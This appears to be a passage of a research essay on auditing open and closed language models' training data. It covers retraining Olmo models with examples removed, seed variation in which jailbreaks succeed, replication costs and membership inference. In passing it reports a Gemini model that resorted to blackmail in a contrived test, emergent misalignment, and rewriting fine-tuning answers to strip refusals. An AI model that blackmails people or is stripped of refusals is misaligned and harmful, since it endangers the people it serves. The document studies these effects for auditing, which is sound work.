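The researchers made repeated training practical by using LoRA on a 1% sample of the fine-tuning data, about 25,000 examples. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of extra weights, called an adapter. The researchers ranked the examples in four ways: with influence functions, with a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, with a version of Goodfire's activation method, and by having Gemini 3 Flash read each example. They then removed the top 10% or 25% and trained a new adapter on the rest.

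For most of the behaviours, removing the examples ranked most responsible worked no better than removing the same number at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" along with a word such as "feeling" or "concern", yet removing the top-ranked 10% didn't make the model validate feelings any less. Deleting all the bold markers from the training data also didn't reduce the share of answers with bold text.

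Refusal was the clear exception. When the researchers removed the examples ranked most responsible for it, the model refused less. They also trained an adapter on coding problems alone, which didn't increase refusals. When they added the 25% of examples ranked most responsible for refusal, refusals returned. Together, these results are good evidence that the examples caused the behaviour.

The classifier also appeared to work for references to ethical frameworks. However, that retrained model scored like the midtrained model on every other behaviour too, so the training had probably just failed to turn it into an assistant.

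### A test where the methods worked

The methods might have failed because they were bad at finding influential examples. To check, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on the mixture caused emergent misalignment, and they knew which examples were responsible. They then used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove.

| Method | Share of removed examples that were risky advice | Misaligned answers after retraining |
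|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | 71% | 12.2% |
| Activation differences | 68% | 6.1% |
| Classifier on activations | 76% | 2.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 0% |

Three of the methods clearly beat random removal. Influence functions barely did, even though they found slightly more of the risky advice than activation differences did. The examples that influence functions missed may have been the more harmful ones.

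This test was much easier than the main experiment because half of the data was harmful, the researchers removed half of the data, and risky financial advice is easy to tell apart from ordinary conversation. The result shows that the methods can find a large, recognisable cause, but not that they could find a few hundred subtle examples among 25,000. Poor rankings may therefore still explain some of the failures.

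### Taught and elicited behaviour

Poor rankings cannot as easily explain the results from adapters trained on narrow data. When Rosser and Lee trained on coding problems alone, or on reasoning and science problems alone, most of the behaviours still appeared. The model became more politically liberal and more inclined to present both sides, although coding problems rarely require either. It used bold text and validated feelings less often than after training on the full sample.

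Their preferred explanation is that fine-tuning mostly elicits these behaviours. A training stage teaches a behaviour if it gives the model a tendency it didn't have before. It elicits a behaviour if the model already had the tendency as part of some character, such as a helpful assistant, and the training makes it adopt that character more often. A simplified formula shows the difference:

rate of behaviour = share of answers given as an assistant × rate of behaviour among those answers

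Fine-tuning can elicit a behaviour by making more answers usable, or teach it by making it more common among usable answers. The midtrained model gave a usable assistant's answer 14.5% of the time, compared with 49% for the fine-tuned one. Suppose both models presented two sides in 60% of their usable answers. The overall rate of two-sided answers would rise from about 9% to 29%, even if no fine-tuning example had taught the model to present both sides. Deleting the examples that present both sides wouldn't prevent this rise, because coding problems also train the model to act as an assistant.

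The researchers tested this by starting the midtrained model's reasoning with "Okay," which is how it often began. They also compared the two models using only usable answers. These adjustments removed the entire difference between the models for some behaviours. A gap remained for bold text, validating feelings and refusal, the same three behaviours that were weaker or absent after training on coding alone.

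Another test cut off answers from the published Olmo 3 just before a behaviour appeared, then had both that model and the midtrained model continue them. The midtrained model again showed most of the behaviours, except validating feelings and refusal, so the published model seems to have learned those two during fine-tuning. But removing examples worked only for refusal, so a behaviour learned in a particular stage doesn't necessarily come from a small group of examples.

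The assistant character could plausibly come from midtraining, since the midtraining mixture contains instructions and worked reasoning. Rosser and Lee say it includes Tulu 3, an older Ai2 collection that also supplied some of the fine-tuning data. They repeated part of their study from the checkpoint before midtraining. That checkpoint almost never gave a usable assistant's answer and needed four times as much fine-tuning, but it then showed mostly the same behaviours. Removing examples worked somewhat better than in the original study, particularly for validating feelings, and training on coding alone reproduced the behaviours less fully.

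The researchers' explanation would predict these changes, but midtraining can't be the only cause if the behaviours also appear without it. The model may have learned some of them during pretraining, or from examples spread thinly through the fine-tuning data.

### Deleting answers and changing them

Removing an example that helps cause a behaviour may have no effect, because the remaining examples may be enough to produce it. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) describes an experiment that shows this. The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 of Ai2's public prompts, using answers from different models. When trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model often doubted that the year was 2026, and it resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. It did both much less when trained on Ai2's original answers.

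They then used Ai2's answers for the 734 prompts where either model's answer mentioned a date, and Gemini's answers for the rest. This removed the confusion about dates, whereas deleting the same 734 prompts had almost no effect. Replacing the answers to 540 prompts involving role-play likewise removed the blackmail, while deleting those prompts did not. The other Gemini answers were apparently enough to produce both behaviours unless the training data also included examples of different behaviour.

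Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, found a similar contrast in four models, including two versions of OLMo 2. They used influence functions to choose 2.5% of the supervised fine-tuning examples, and studied how changing them affected whether the models declined to answer questions with no reliable answer. Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects. Rewriting the answers in those examples made the models decline more or less often, depending on the rewrite.

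They also tested refusals in OLMo 2 7B. The original model scored 84.1% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, where a higher score means safer behaviour. Deleting the examples that supposedly most encouraged refusal lowered the score only to 82.5%, but rewriting them so that the responses complied lowered it to 41.6%. Rewriting random examples in the same way lowered it to 63.1%, so the choice of examples mattered. On another test of harmful requests, however, rewriting random examples reduced safety almost as much as rewriting the selected ones.

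Rewriting examples can mislead an auditor about what caused a behaviour, because it removes the original answers and also trains the model on new ones. If the model then changes, the new answers may have caused the change, and the originals may have had little effect. Label swapping in OLMo 2 has the same problem. The 63% reduction in harmful compliance from removing pairs is therefore better evidence of its cause than the 78% reduction from swapping labels, which is better evidence of how to fix it.

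### Reconciling the two Olmo studies

Both studies suggest that specific examples teach a model when to refuse. The harmful behaviour in OLMo 2 is a failure to refuse, and refusal was also the behaviour that Rosser and Lee could remove, so the results conflict less than they seem to. This is plausible because text written for other purposes contains few refusals by an AI assistant but many examples of clear formatting and balanced argument.

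Luo and colleagues' deletion result seems to contradict this, but they deleted only 2.5% of the examples and chose them with influence functions. Rosser and Lee removed at least 10% and had more success with refusal when they used the classifier or Gemini.

The type of training may also matter. A preference pair that favours compliance directly trains the model not to refuse, so a few thousand such pairs can plausibly have a large effect. Supervised fine-tuning only gives the model answers to imitate, and each answer demonstrates many behaviours at once.

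A third possibility is that fine-tuning does teach the broad behaviours, but through small cues in most of the examples. According to Google DeepMind, the models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 generated the answers in Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning data. Their tendencies could therefore appear in the coding answers as well as the conversations. Training on coding alone would then reproduce the behaviours even if midtraining hadn't formed an assistant character.

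The three explanations make different predictions.

| Test | A few examples taught the behaviour | Cues in most examples taught it | Midtraining formed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the highest-ranked examples | Large fall | Little more than random removal | Little more than random removal |
| Fine-tune on coding alone | Behaviour absent | Behaviour present | Behaviour present |
| Prompt the midtrained model to act as an assistant | Behaviour absent | Behaviour absent | Behaviour present |
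| Have a different model rewrite all the answers | Behaviour changes | Behaviour changes | Behaviour mostly stays |
| Leave assistant-like text out of midtraining | Behaviour stays | Behaviour stays | Behaviour weakens |

Refusal fits the first explanation best. The political lean and the habit of presenting both sides fit the third, since they seem to have been present before fine-tuning. Validating feelings is probably closest to the second, though it was weaker after training on coding alone than expected from the table. The seven behaviours can have different causes, so no single explanation has to account for all of them.

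The reduced training run probably biases the results towards elicitation, however. Twenty-five thousand examples may be enough to bring out an existing character but too few to teach much new, and LoRA further limits how much the model can change. The published Olmo 3, which trained on about 100 times as many examples, gave usable answers 98% of the time, twice as often as the reduced version. Some behaviours that looked elicited may therefore come more from fine-tuning in the published model.

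### Experiments that could separate the explanations

OLMo 2's preference training also made the model use bold text about six times as often and give longer replies to greetings. Xiao and Aranguri found preference pairs that matched these changes but tested only the harmful behaviour by retraining. Someone could remove the pairs that favour bold text and repeat the training. A sharp fall in bold text would suggest that broad habits learned from preference data can be easy to trace, and that the type of training explains much of the difference between the studies. If bold text fell no more than it did after removing random pairs, the type of behaviour would be the more likely explanation.

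To test the role of midtraining, researchers could repeat that stage for Olmo 3 7B with ordinary documents in place of the instructions and other assistant-like text. They would then fine-tune the result and the original midtrained model on the same examples. This would isolate the effect of the assistant-like text better than skipping midtraining altogether, which also removes mathematics and code from the training data. Midtraining uses less than 2% as many tokens as pretraining, so the experiment would take a lot of compute but much less than training a model from scratch.

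The easiest test is to keep the coding prompts and have another model write the answers, preferably one with different politics. If the fine-tuned model's politics shifted with the new answers, cues in the coding data would be the likely cause. If its politics stayed the same, midtraining or pretraining would be more likely. Both versions should use full fine-tuning at least once, to check that LoRA isn't determining the result.

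### The data and checkpoints these studies needed

Xiao and Aranguri needed the checkpoint from just before preference training to show that this stage introduced the harmful behaviour in OLMo 2, and they needed the original preference pairs to test the cause. They say they chose OLMo because no other recent, competitive open models came with both.

Rosser and Lee needed the fine-tuning examples and the midtrained checkpoint, and they used the checkpoint from before midtraining to test their explanation. With only the finished model, they could have measured its political lean, but they could not have found that much of it was already present before fine-tuning.

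Neither study required the pretraining corpus. The pretraining and midtraining data matter when an auditor wants to know where an elicited behaviour came from, because the fine-tuning examples won't show its origin. If a developer published its post-training data and checkpoints but kept its earlier data private, outsiders could audit refusal well but would struggle to explain most of the other behaviours that Rosser and Lee studied.

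Developers of closed models can run these experiments internally. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports that most safety-relevant behaviour in Gemini seems to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, rather than from reinforcement learning. Outsiders can't repeat that test, because they have neither Gemini's fine-tuning data nor its pretrained checkpoint.

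## Repeating a training run

Replaying a training run means repeating the same computation and getting the same weights, as Gensyn's OPEN-1B allows. Replicating it means following the same recipe with new random choices and checking whether the new model behaves like the old one. A replay shows what the developer did, but not whether the data would have led to the same behaviour with another random seed, because every replay of OPEN-1B uses the original seed.

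To test whether a data source explains a model's behaviour, an auditor can train one model with the source and one without it. If the models behave differently, either the source or the random seed could have caused the difference, and the auditor needs more runs to tell which.

### How much models trained on the same data differ

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, took five sizes of EleutherAI's Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and trained each on the same corpus with nine new seeds for the starting weights and data order. With the originals, that made 50 runs. Average scores on multiple-choice tests were stable. Only two runs stood out, both at the largest size, and both had loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the loss during training.

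Individual answers varied much more. The researchers measured agreement between models with Cohen's κ:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

By the end of training, κ was about 0.5. On a four-option test, where two models guessing at random would agree on about 25% of the questions, this means that two models gave the same answer to roughly 62%. Models can therefore have the same score while getting different questions right.

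In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) looked for the same instability in refusals. They started from base models with a billion weights that Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had trained for Ai2's *DataDecide* project, on 25 different corpora with three seeds each. They gave every base model the same safety post-training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. Each model answered 3,212 jailbreaks (prompts that wrap a harmful request in text meant to get past refusals) 20 times. For each pair of models, they correlated how often each jailbreak worked, correcting for the noise in so few answers.

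| What the two models had in common | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same base model, post-trained twice | 0.984 |
| The same corpus and seed, pretrained twice (one corpus only) | 0.844 |
| The same corpus, with different seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither corpus nor seed | 0.779 |

Repeating pretraining on the same corpus with a different seed changed which jailbreaks worked, and switching to a different corpus as well added far less change. Of 91 jailbreak templates, the same one was the most successful on both models in only 27% of pairs trained from different seeds. An auditor who finds that a certain jailbreak works on a model therefore has little reason to attribute this to the corpus.

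Chang and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation between models in overall jailbreak success rate to the corpus, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the post-training seed. These shares are uncertain, and the interval for the corpus runs from 12% to 70%.

The 0.844 in the table comes from an attempt to repeat one of Ai2's runs with the same seed on different hardware. The new models differed from the original nearly as much as models with new seeds did. Sharing only the starting weights, or only the data order, had no detectable effect on how much models differed. An auditor therefore can't eliminate the effect of chance by keeping the seed fixed when removing a data source. Reproducible arithmetic would remove the rounding differences, but removing documents changes the training batches, which is probably enough to make the run diverge from the original.

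The automatic judge in this study often missed refusals. It put the average success rate of the jailbreaks at 53%, whereas a check of its labels suggested 28%. When the researchers labelled answers from four of the models by hand, models from the same pretraining run still resembled each other more than models from separate runs.

### Separating a data effect from chance

Suppose an auditor trains three models with a data source and three without it, all with different seeds, and measures how often each complies with harmful requests.

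| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the source | 28% | 33% | 32% | 31% |
| Without the source | 29% | 24% | 25% | 26% |

An auditor who had only the first run of each kind would conclude that the source slightly reduces compliance. The averages suggest that it raises compliance by 5 points. The auditor compares this difference with the spread among runs on the same data to see whether chance could explain it.

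1. In each group, take each run's distance from the group's average, square it, add up the squares and divide by the number of runs minus one. Both groups give (9 + 4 + 1) ÷ 2, or 7.
2. Calculate the standard error of the difference, √(7 ÷ 3 + 7 ÷ 3), which is about 2.2 points.
3. Multiply by 2.78, the value that Student's t-distribution gives for a 95% interval with three runs in each group. The margin is 6 points.

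The estimated effect is 5 points, give or take 6, so chance could explain it. A difference of 12 points with the same spread would be convincing, because the interval would run from 6 to 18. Increasing the runs to four in each group, with the same spread, would reduce the margin to about 4.6 points, and a difference of 5 would just exceed it.

The noise in this example is realistic. In the jailbreak study, estimating a corpus's average from a single model gave a standard error of 3.44 points. With one model per corpus, two corpora would have to differ by about 9.5 points for the difference to be significant at the 95% level, and few of the 25 corpora were that far apart. Comparing one model from each of two corpora ranked the corpora in the wrong order 23.4% of the time, judged against the average of all six models from each corpus. With three pretraining runs per corpus, the standard error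 falls to 1.99 points.

Large effects can still be detected despite noise of this size. Tice and colleagues reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 9% by adding stories about well-behaved AI to the training data. That drop is very unlikely to be due to the random seed, although they measured a different behaviour in larger models.

*No Safe Dose* (2026) compares image generators, not language models, trained with several seeds. Five models trained on data with 1.21% unsafe images produced unsafe images 21.5% to 22.1% of the time (95% interval), and five trained on data with none did so 16.7% to 18.8% of the time. These intervals are too narrow. Their width implies that the 25 measurements in each group were treated as independent, although they came from only five models measured five times each. Allowing for this widens the clean group's interval to roughly 15% to 20%, which still doesn't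 overlap with the other group's, so the training data probably did make a difference.

Seeds matter in fine-tuning as well. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on the same ordinary instructions with five seeds. After four passes through the data, it fulfilled between 73% and 82% of unsafe requests, depending on the seed. Fine-tuning on either of the two public instruction datasets they used made both open models they tested substantially more harmful, so the direction of the effect was much more reliable than its size. The increase was much smaller when they replaced the datasets' answers with the Llama model's own.

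The amount of noise also depends on the behaviour. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds of safety fine-tuning on a Qwen model with 8 billion weights. The largest gap between seeds was 2.3 points for unsafe answers to harmful requests, but 8 points for refusals of harmless ones. An auditor can't measure the noise in one behaviour and assume it applies to another.

Some of the variation has nothing to do with training. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a fixed model, sampled repeatedly at a setting that allows varied answers, switched between refusing and complying on 12% to 24% of prompts. Collecting more answers from the same model takes little compute and reduces this noise, but it won't show how the next training run would turn out.

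The evidence on how much chance affects emergent misalignment is less direct. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tried different learning schedules on one narrow dataset and found no strong run that learned the data equally well while staying better behaved. This makes it less likely that the effect is an accident of one training path, although the experiment didn't compare seeds. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out that measured rates of misalignment also depend on the questions, the judge and the thresholds, so a replication has to keep those the same. They found that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in quite different ways, which makes matching the overall rate a weak test of whether a rerun reproduced the behaviour.

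### The cost of a second Olmo 3

The $2.75 million estimate for the 32B Think model covers the cost of the whole cluster for 56 days, including evaluations and searches for good settings. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives the processor time for the final runs alone. The base figures here include the first round of supervised fine-tuning, which the Think and Instruct versions share.

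| Final run | H100-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 246,513 | $493,000 |
| 7B Think, remaining post-training | 10,046 | $20,000 |
| 7B Instruct, remaining post-training | 4,169 | $8,000 |
| 32B base | 1,120,912 | $2,242,000 |
| 32B Think, remaining post-training | 96,561 | $193,000 |
| 32B Instruct, remaining post-training | 7,128 | $14,000 |

A second 7B Think model would therefore cost about $510,000, and a second 32B Think model about $2.4 million. Epoch AI uses a range of $1.50 to $3 per hour for a rented H100, which gives $385,000 to $770,000 for the 7B model and $1.8 million to $3.7 million for the 32B model.

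Following the published recipe costs much less than developing it. Morrison and colleagues put the experiments and failed runs behind Olmo 3 at 6.85 million H100-hours, or $13.7 million at $2 an hour.

A large company or a government AI institute could pay for a second 7B model without much difficulty. A university group that owns 64 H100s would need about five and a half months to train the 7B Think model and more than two years to train the 32B. One extra run isn't enough, because the six-model comparison above would require five new models, assuming the released one served as the sixth. Those five would cost about $2.6 million for the 7B or $12 million for the 32B, which few organisations would spend to test one claim about one data source.

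### Restarting from a checkpoint

Ai2 publishes its intermediate checkpoints, so an auditor can repeat the later stages of training without rerunning the earlier ones. At the training speeds Ettinger and colleagues report, midtraining on 100 billion tokens takes about 3,600 H100-hours for the 7B model and 14,000 for the 32B, or roughly $7,000 and $28,000. Repeating preference training costs far less.

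Repeating only post-training saves resources but ignores the variation between pretraining runs. If the 32% and 19% shares from the jailbreak study apply, post-training one base model three times reduces the standard error for its corpus only from 3.44 points to about 3.0, compared with 1.99 for three separate pretraining runs. The three models would also behave very similarly, so an auditor could easily mistake their agreement for strong evidence about the corpus.

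This matters less if the claim is about a particular model. Goodfire asked what certain preference pairs did to OLMo 2, and the right experiment starts from OLMo 2's own checkpoint and changes the pairs. The results don't show whether the same pairs would have the same effect on another model pretrained on the same corpus.

### Using small models to predict large ones

To check a claim about pretraining data, an auditor can train small models on each version of the corpus and assume that the ranking will hold for larger ones. Magnusson and colleagues built *DataDecide* to test this assumption. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion weights, on each of 25 corpora. For every pair of corpora, they checked whether the one that produced the better small models also produced the better 1-billion-weight models, whose performance they averaged over three seeds.

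By comparing models with 150 million weights, researchers correctly predicted which of two corpora would be better for a 1B model about 80% of the time, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Training one of these small models takes roughly 2% of the computation for a 1B model. Eight methods that extrapolated from a curve fitted through several sizes did no better for the same amount of computation. It helped more to measure the probability a small model gave to the correct answer, instead of counting correct answers. With that measurement, the researchers could predict the better corpus over 80% of the time on several tests with just 0.01% of the computation.

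Prediction accuracy varied a lot between tests. SocialIQA, the test on which Matlin and colleagues found their clearest effect of pretraining documents, was hard to predict at every size. Small models would therefore be a poor way to check that result.

*DataDecide* also measured only abilities and did not test refusals or other safety behaviour, and its largest models had a seventh as many weights as the smaller Olmo 3. The 80% may therefore not carry over to how a 32B assistant handles harmful requests. Even under favourable conditions, one comparison in five was wrong, so small models are better suited to choosing which large experiments to run than to settling a dispute.

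### Reading the log of someone else's run

Outsiders can check openly logged runs with almost no effort. Marin's retrospectives and Olmo 3's training logs can show whether something unusual happened during the run. Both outliers in *PolyPythias* had loss spikes, so a log without spikes is mild evidence that the model is typical of models trained with its recipe. A log can't show how much the model's refusals would change with another seed.

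Marin is a separate attempt to build an open model, not a replication of Olmo 3. Marin's 32B base model scores 49.3 on Ai2's group of mathematics tests and Olmo 3's scores 61.9, but the projects differ in too many ways to say how much of that gap comes from the data. Shared findings are more informative. Both teams found that leaked GSM8K problems did not raise the score on that test, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of one seed or one corpus.

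### Independent reruns of Olmo models

The jailbreak study is the closest documented case of an outside rerun. Chang and colleagues, who work at Cerulean Labs and two Taiwanese universities, pretrained one of Ai2's 1B *DataDecide* models twice more from its original seed, using Ai2's code, data and starting weights. They then applied the same post-training to the new models and Ai2's, and compared their behaviour.

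The two new runs correlated with Ai2's model at 0.839 and 0.842, and with each other at 0.851, a difference small enough to be chance. An auditor would expect this result if Ai2 had described its training accurately, although the comparison would probably miss a small undisclosed addition to the data. If a 1B model trains as efficiently as Olmo 3 7B, each run would cost only about $1,000, which helps explain why an outside team could repeat the training.

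The study also offers a way to detect a fake replication, in which someone just trains the released weights a little further. The pattern of successful jailbreaks matched each model to the other model from the same pretraining run in all 75 cases. The researchers tested this with only one post-training recipe, so a more heavily modified copy might go undetected.

Other candidates do not provide an independent comparison. In *Estimate cost of training the modal may be $30000*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, nib12345 quotes a description of AMD pretraining AMD-OLMo-1B on 64 of its own processors. The post doesn't compare that model's behaviour with Ai2's, and nib12345 says the $30,000 guess may be completely wrong. Lambda's *Open model, open metrics* reports that Olmo Hybrid 7B was trained on 3 trillion tokens in seven days on 512 newer Nvidia processors, but Ai2 took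 part in that run and had changed the model's architecture.

It is unclear whether anyone outside Ai2 has retrained a released Olmo 2 or Olmo 3 model from scratch and compared its behaviour with the original. None of the audits of those models described in earlier sections did so.

### Whether the option to replicate is enough

Supporters of open data can argue that the possibility of replication makes developers more careful, even if nobody has yet repeated a full run. A developer that publishes its recipe can't know which part an outsider will test, and only one competitor, institute or university needs to be interested enough to try. Smaller checks have already had consequences, as when Ai2 fixed the leaked ZebraLogic puzzles after outsiders found them in its data. A developer that keeps its data secret is much less likely to be corrected in this way.

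If nobody repeats a training run, the option to do so can only act as a deterrent, and its strength depends on how likely a repeat is and how clear its result would be. For the pretraining of a 32B model, a repeat is unlikely and its result would be unclear. It would cost millions of dollars, and if the new model behaved differently, the developer could plausibly attribute the difference to the random seed. Ruling that out would take several more runs.

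The objection is convincing for large-scale pretraining. It is weaker for 1B models and much weaker for post-training, where outsiders already delete examples, retrain and publish results that Ai2 might not welcome. Outsiders could therefore realistically refute a claim about Ai2's preference data, but mostly not a claim that some pretraining source shaped the 32B model's behaviour.

Ai2 could narrow the gap by releasing more than one seed of its larger models, as it did for *DataDecide*. Other researchers have trained ten 7B models that differ only in their starting weights, but van der Wal and colleagues note that the checkpoints aren't public. Each of those models took about 15,000 hours on older A100 processors and trained on only 210 billion tokens, compared with nearly 6 trillion for Olmo 3 7B. Two more seeds of the Olmo 3 7B base would cost about $1 million, and all later auditors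 could use them to estimate how much of an effect was due to chance.

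## Checking models whose data or fine-tuning is closed

Most people use closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude, or products built by fine-tuning an open model on private data. Outsiders can't search the private data or retrain the model with some of that data removed, which rules out most of the methods researchers have used on Olmo. The table compares what an outsider can check, assuming the closed fine-tune started from a fully open model such as Olmo 3.

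| Claim | Fully open model | Closed fine-tune of a fully open model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence: the model behaves in a certain way | Yes, by testing the model | Yes, though sometimes only through the company's own service | Yes, but only through the developer's service |
| Explanation: certain data caused the behaviour | Sometimes for post-training data, seldom for pretraining data because of the cost | Only whether the original model already behaved that way | No |
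| Novelty: a problem was not in the training data | Yes for exact wording, less reliably for reworded versions | An outsider can refute the claim but not confirm it | An outsider can refute the claim only if the model recites the problem |
| Absence: the model never trained on certain material | Yes, if the published record is complete and the search is reliable | An outsider can refute the claim but not confirm it | An outsider can refute the claim only if the model recites the material |

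### How a hidden stage breaks the chain

Suppose a bank fine-tunes Olmo 3 on its own records, and the resulting assistant steers customers towards expensive loans. An auditor searches Olmo 3's corpus and finds thousands of pages that promote such loans. Those pages might explain the behaviour, but so might the bank's records, which the auditor can't read. The bank could truthfully advertise that its assistant is built on a model with public training data, but customers still couldn't find out why it recommends a loan.

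The share of the training text that is public is a poor measure of how much of a model's behaviour that text explains, since Ye and colleagues changed models' behaviour with only about 150 examples.

The auditor can put the same questions to the published Olmo 3. If it gives balanced advice, the problem probably comes from the bank's training data or from written instructions that the bank adds to each conversation. If Olmo 3 also favours the loans, its public training is enough to produce the behaviour, although the bank's records may have strengthened it. However, Rosser and Lee found that fine-tuning can bring out tendencies that a model acquired earlier, so a behaviour that appears only after the bank's fine-tuning may still come partly from Olmo 3's public data.

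A match in Olmo 3's corpus still refutes a claim that a text is novel or absent from the training data, but a failed search doesn't confirm the claim, because the text could be in the bank's records.

The auditor also has to trust the bank about which model it started from, unless the weights are available for comparison. The pattern of successful jailbreaks might help identify the starting model. In the jailbreak study described earlier, models from the same pretraining run were correctly matched using this pattern, but the study used only one post-training recipe.

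### Guessing whether a text was in the training data

Membership inference is an attempt to work out from a model's outputs whether its developer trained it on a given text. Training on a text makes the text more probable, so the simplest score is the average log-likelihood of its tokens:

score = (1 ÷ n) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it)

where n is the number of tokens in the text. The auditor chooses a threshold and guesses that the model trained on every text that scores above it. The false-positive rate is the share of texts outside the training data that score above the threshold anyway.

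Researchers often summarise a method by its AUC, the probability that a random training text scores higher than a random text from outside the training data. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

Some text is easy to predict whether or not the model trained on it. A standard legal disclaimer that the model never saw may score higher than an unusual poem that it did see. Many methods therefore adjust for predictability. One of the simplest, Zlib, does this using how far an ordinary file-compression program can shrink the text. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (Ke, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead subtracts a multiple of the model's uncertainty from its loss, so that a low loss counts for more where the model was unsure what would come next.

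Researchers can measure how well such methods work only on models whose training data is known, so they must test tools meant for closed models on open ones. *OLMo-Detect* tests 18 methods on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Its texts from outside the training data match the training texts in vocabulary and, where possible, in date and quality. The paper also uses searches of the public corpus to exclude outside texts that overlap with it too much.

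Zlib had the best average AUC, 0.68 across all stages and model sizes, but only 0.59 on pretraining text. Curated mathematics, such as GSM8K problems, was much easier to detect than other material. Detection improved as models grew from 1 to 13 billion weights but hardly any further at 32 billion, so even larger closed models won't necessarily be easier to audit. The main findings also held for Olmo 3 and two other families of open models.

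Many methods had looked more successful than they were because of how researchers tested them. WikiMIA, a popular benchmark, takes its training texts from before 2017 and its non-training texts from after 2023, so a method can do well by recognising old text, without detecting anything about the model's training. When *OLMo-Detect* deliberately mismatched the two groups, AUCs shifted by up to 0.42. Ke and colleagues report that their method improves the average AUC by up to 3.5%, but they tested it partly on WikiMIA and another benchmark that separates texts by date. An improvement of that size is hard to interpret when a mismatch between the groups can have a much larger effect.

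### An experiment with randomly chosen documents

The best way to avoid such mismatches is to decide at random which texts the model trains on. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* by repeating the official 50-billion-token midtraining of OLMo 2 1B. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, matched on source, length and how well the model already predicted them. A coin toss decided which document in each pair went into the training data.

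They used the same seed and data order as Ai2's own run and replaced only 0.135% of the tokens. Ai2's released model therefore served as a nearly perfect reference, because it had gone through the same training without the inserted documents. The score for a document d was

reference score = L(d, retrained model) − L(d, Ai2's model)

where L is the average log-likelihood per token. The main results cover 4,832 pairs from arXiv, Wikipedia and Stack Exchange. Before training, the team searched OLMo 2's public corpus to make sure it shared no passage of 40 words or more with these documents.

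Training on a document a single time raised its score by 0.0221 more than its partner's, which is about a 2% increase in the geometric mean probability per token. This effect was clear across thousands of pairs but usually too small to distinguish from other differences in a single document. The reference score had an AUC of 0.767 but identified only 3.8% of the inserted documents at a 1% false positive rate.

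Suppose a publisher tests 10,000 articles, 1,000 of which the developer trained on. At those rates, the method would correctly flag 38 of the 1,000 and wrongly flag 90 of the other 9,000, so most of the accusations would be false. Banaei and colleagues raised the detection rate to 31.4% by adjusting for the model's uncertainty about each token and setting a separate threshold for each source. Both refinements still relied on Ai2's matching run, and for a closed model, nobody outside the developer has an equivalent. Without a reference model, the AUC stayed within 0.07 of chance.

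Repeated documents were easier to detect. At the same 1% false-positive rate, the method began to catch most of them when the model had trained on them between four and eight times. Timing also mattered, because documents from early in the stage kept at most 21% of their peak effect by its end. Later post-training erased much less, leaving 89% of the average effect.

Groups of documents gave much better evidence than single ones. With 13 matched pairs, a statistical test had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection, at the 5% significance level. The test needed 14 pairs when the reference was an Ai2 run with a different seed, and 87 when it was the public checkpoint from before midtraining. A publisher with a large archive is therefore in a far better position than a novelist with one book. But the publisher also needs similar documents that the developer definitely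 didn't use, and a closed developer is unlikely to supply a reference model.

### Why a high score isn't proof

Researchers disagree about how far to trust membership inference. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) cites a 2024 paper by Jie Zhang and colleagues, *Membership inference attacks cannot prove that a model was trained on your data*.

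The main obstacle to proving that a model was trained on a text is estimating the false-positive rate. An accuser needs to know how high the text would have scored if the developer had left it out of the training data, which would take a second model trained the same way without the text. The accuser can compare the text's score with those of other texts instead, but those texts may be easier or harder to predict for reasons unrelated to training.

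In the OLMo 2 experiment, arXiv papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted still gained 0.0421 per token, because the model had trained on other arXiv papers. Inserting an arXiv paper once added only another 0.0232. A scientist who saw the model become better at predicting her paper might therefore conclude that the developer had used it, even if the developer had used only similar papers.

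Authors can get stronger evidence by planning ahead. Earlier researchers planted "copyright traps", known passages inserted to measure their effect later. An author could write 100 nonsense sentences of the same kind, publish one at random and keep the other 99 secret. If a model that never trained on the published sentence ranks all 100, that sentence has a 1 in 100 chance of coming first. The random choice makes the comparison fair, so the author doesn't need a second model. But she has to plant the sentence before the developer collects its data, and probably repeat it, since a single exposure is hard to detect. The method can't help with books already published.

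### Using the base model as a reference

Access to the original model gives an auditor of a closed fine-tune an advantage over an auditor of a closed model. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, use the original as a reference when they test whether a company fine-tuned a model on certain documents. A text that was always easy to predict will score well on both models, so comparing them helps separate the effect of fine-tuning from the text's own predictability.

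Their framework, published in November 2026, works as follows:

1. Split each document into chunks and calculate several scores for each chunk. One is based on the average log-likelihood, and another uses only the least predictable tokens.
2. Take some documents whose membership is already known, and use them to learn how much weight to give each score.
3. Combine the results for the chunks into one score per document, using a method that lets a few strong chunks stand out instead of averaging them away.
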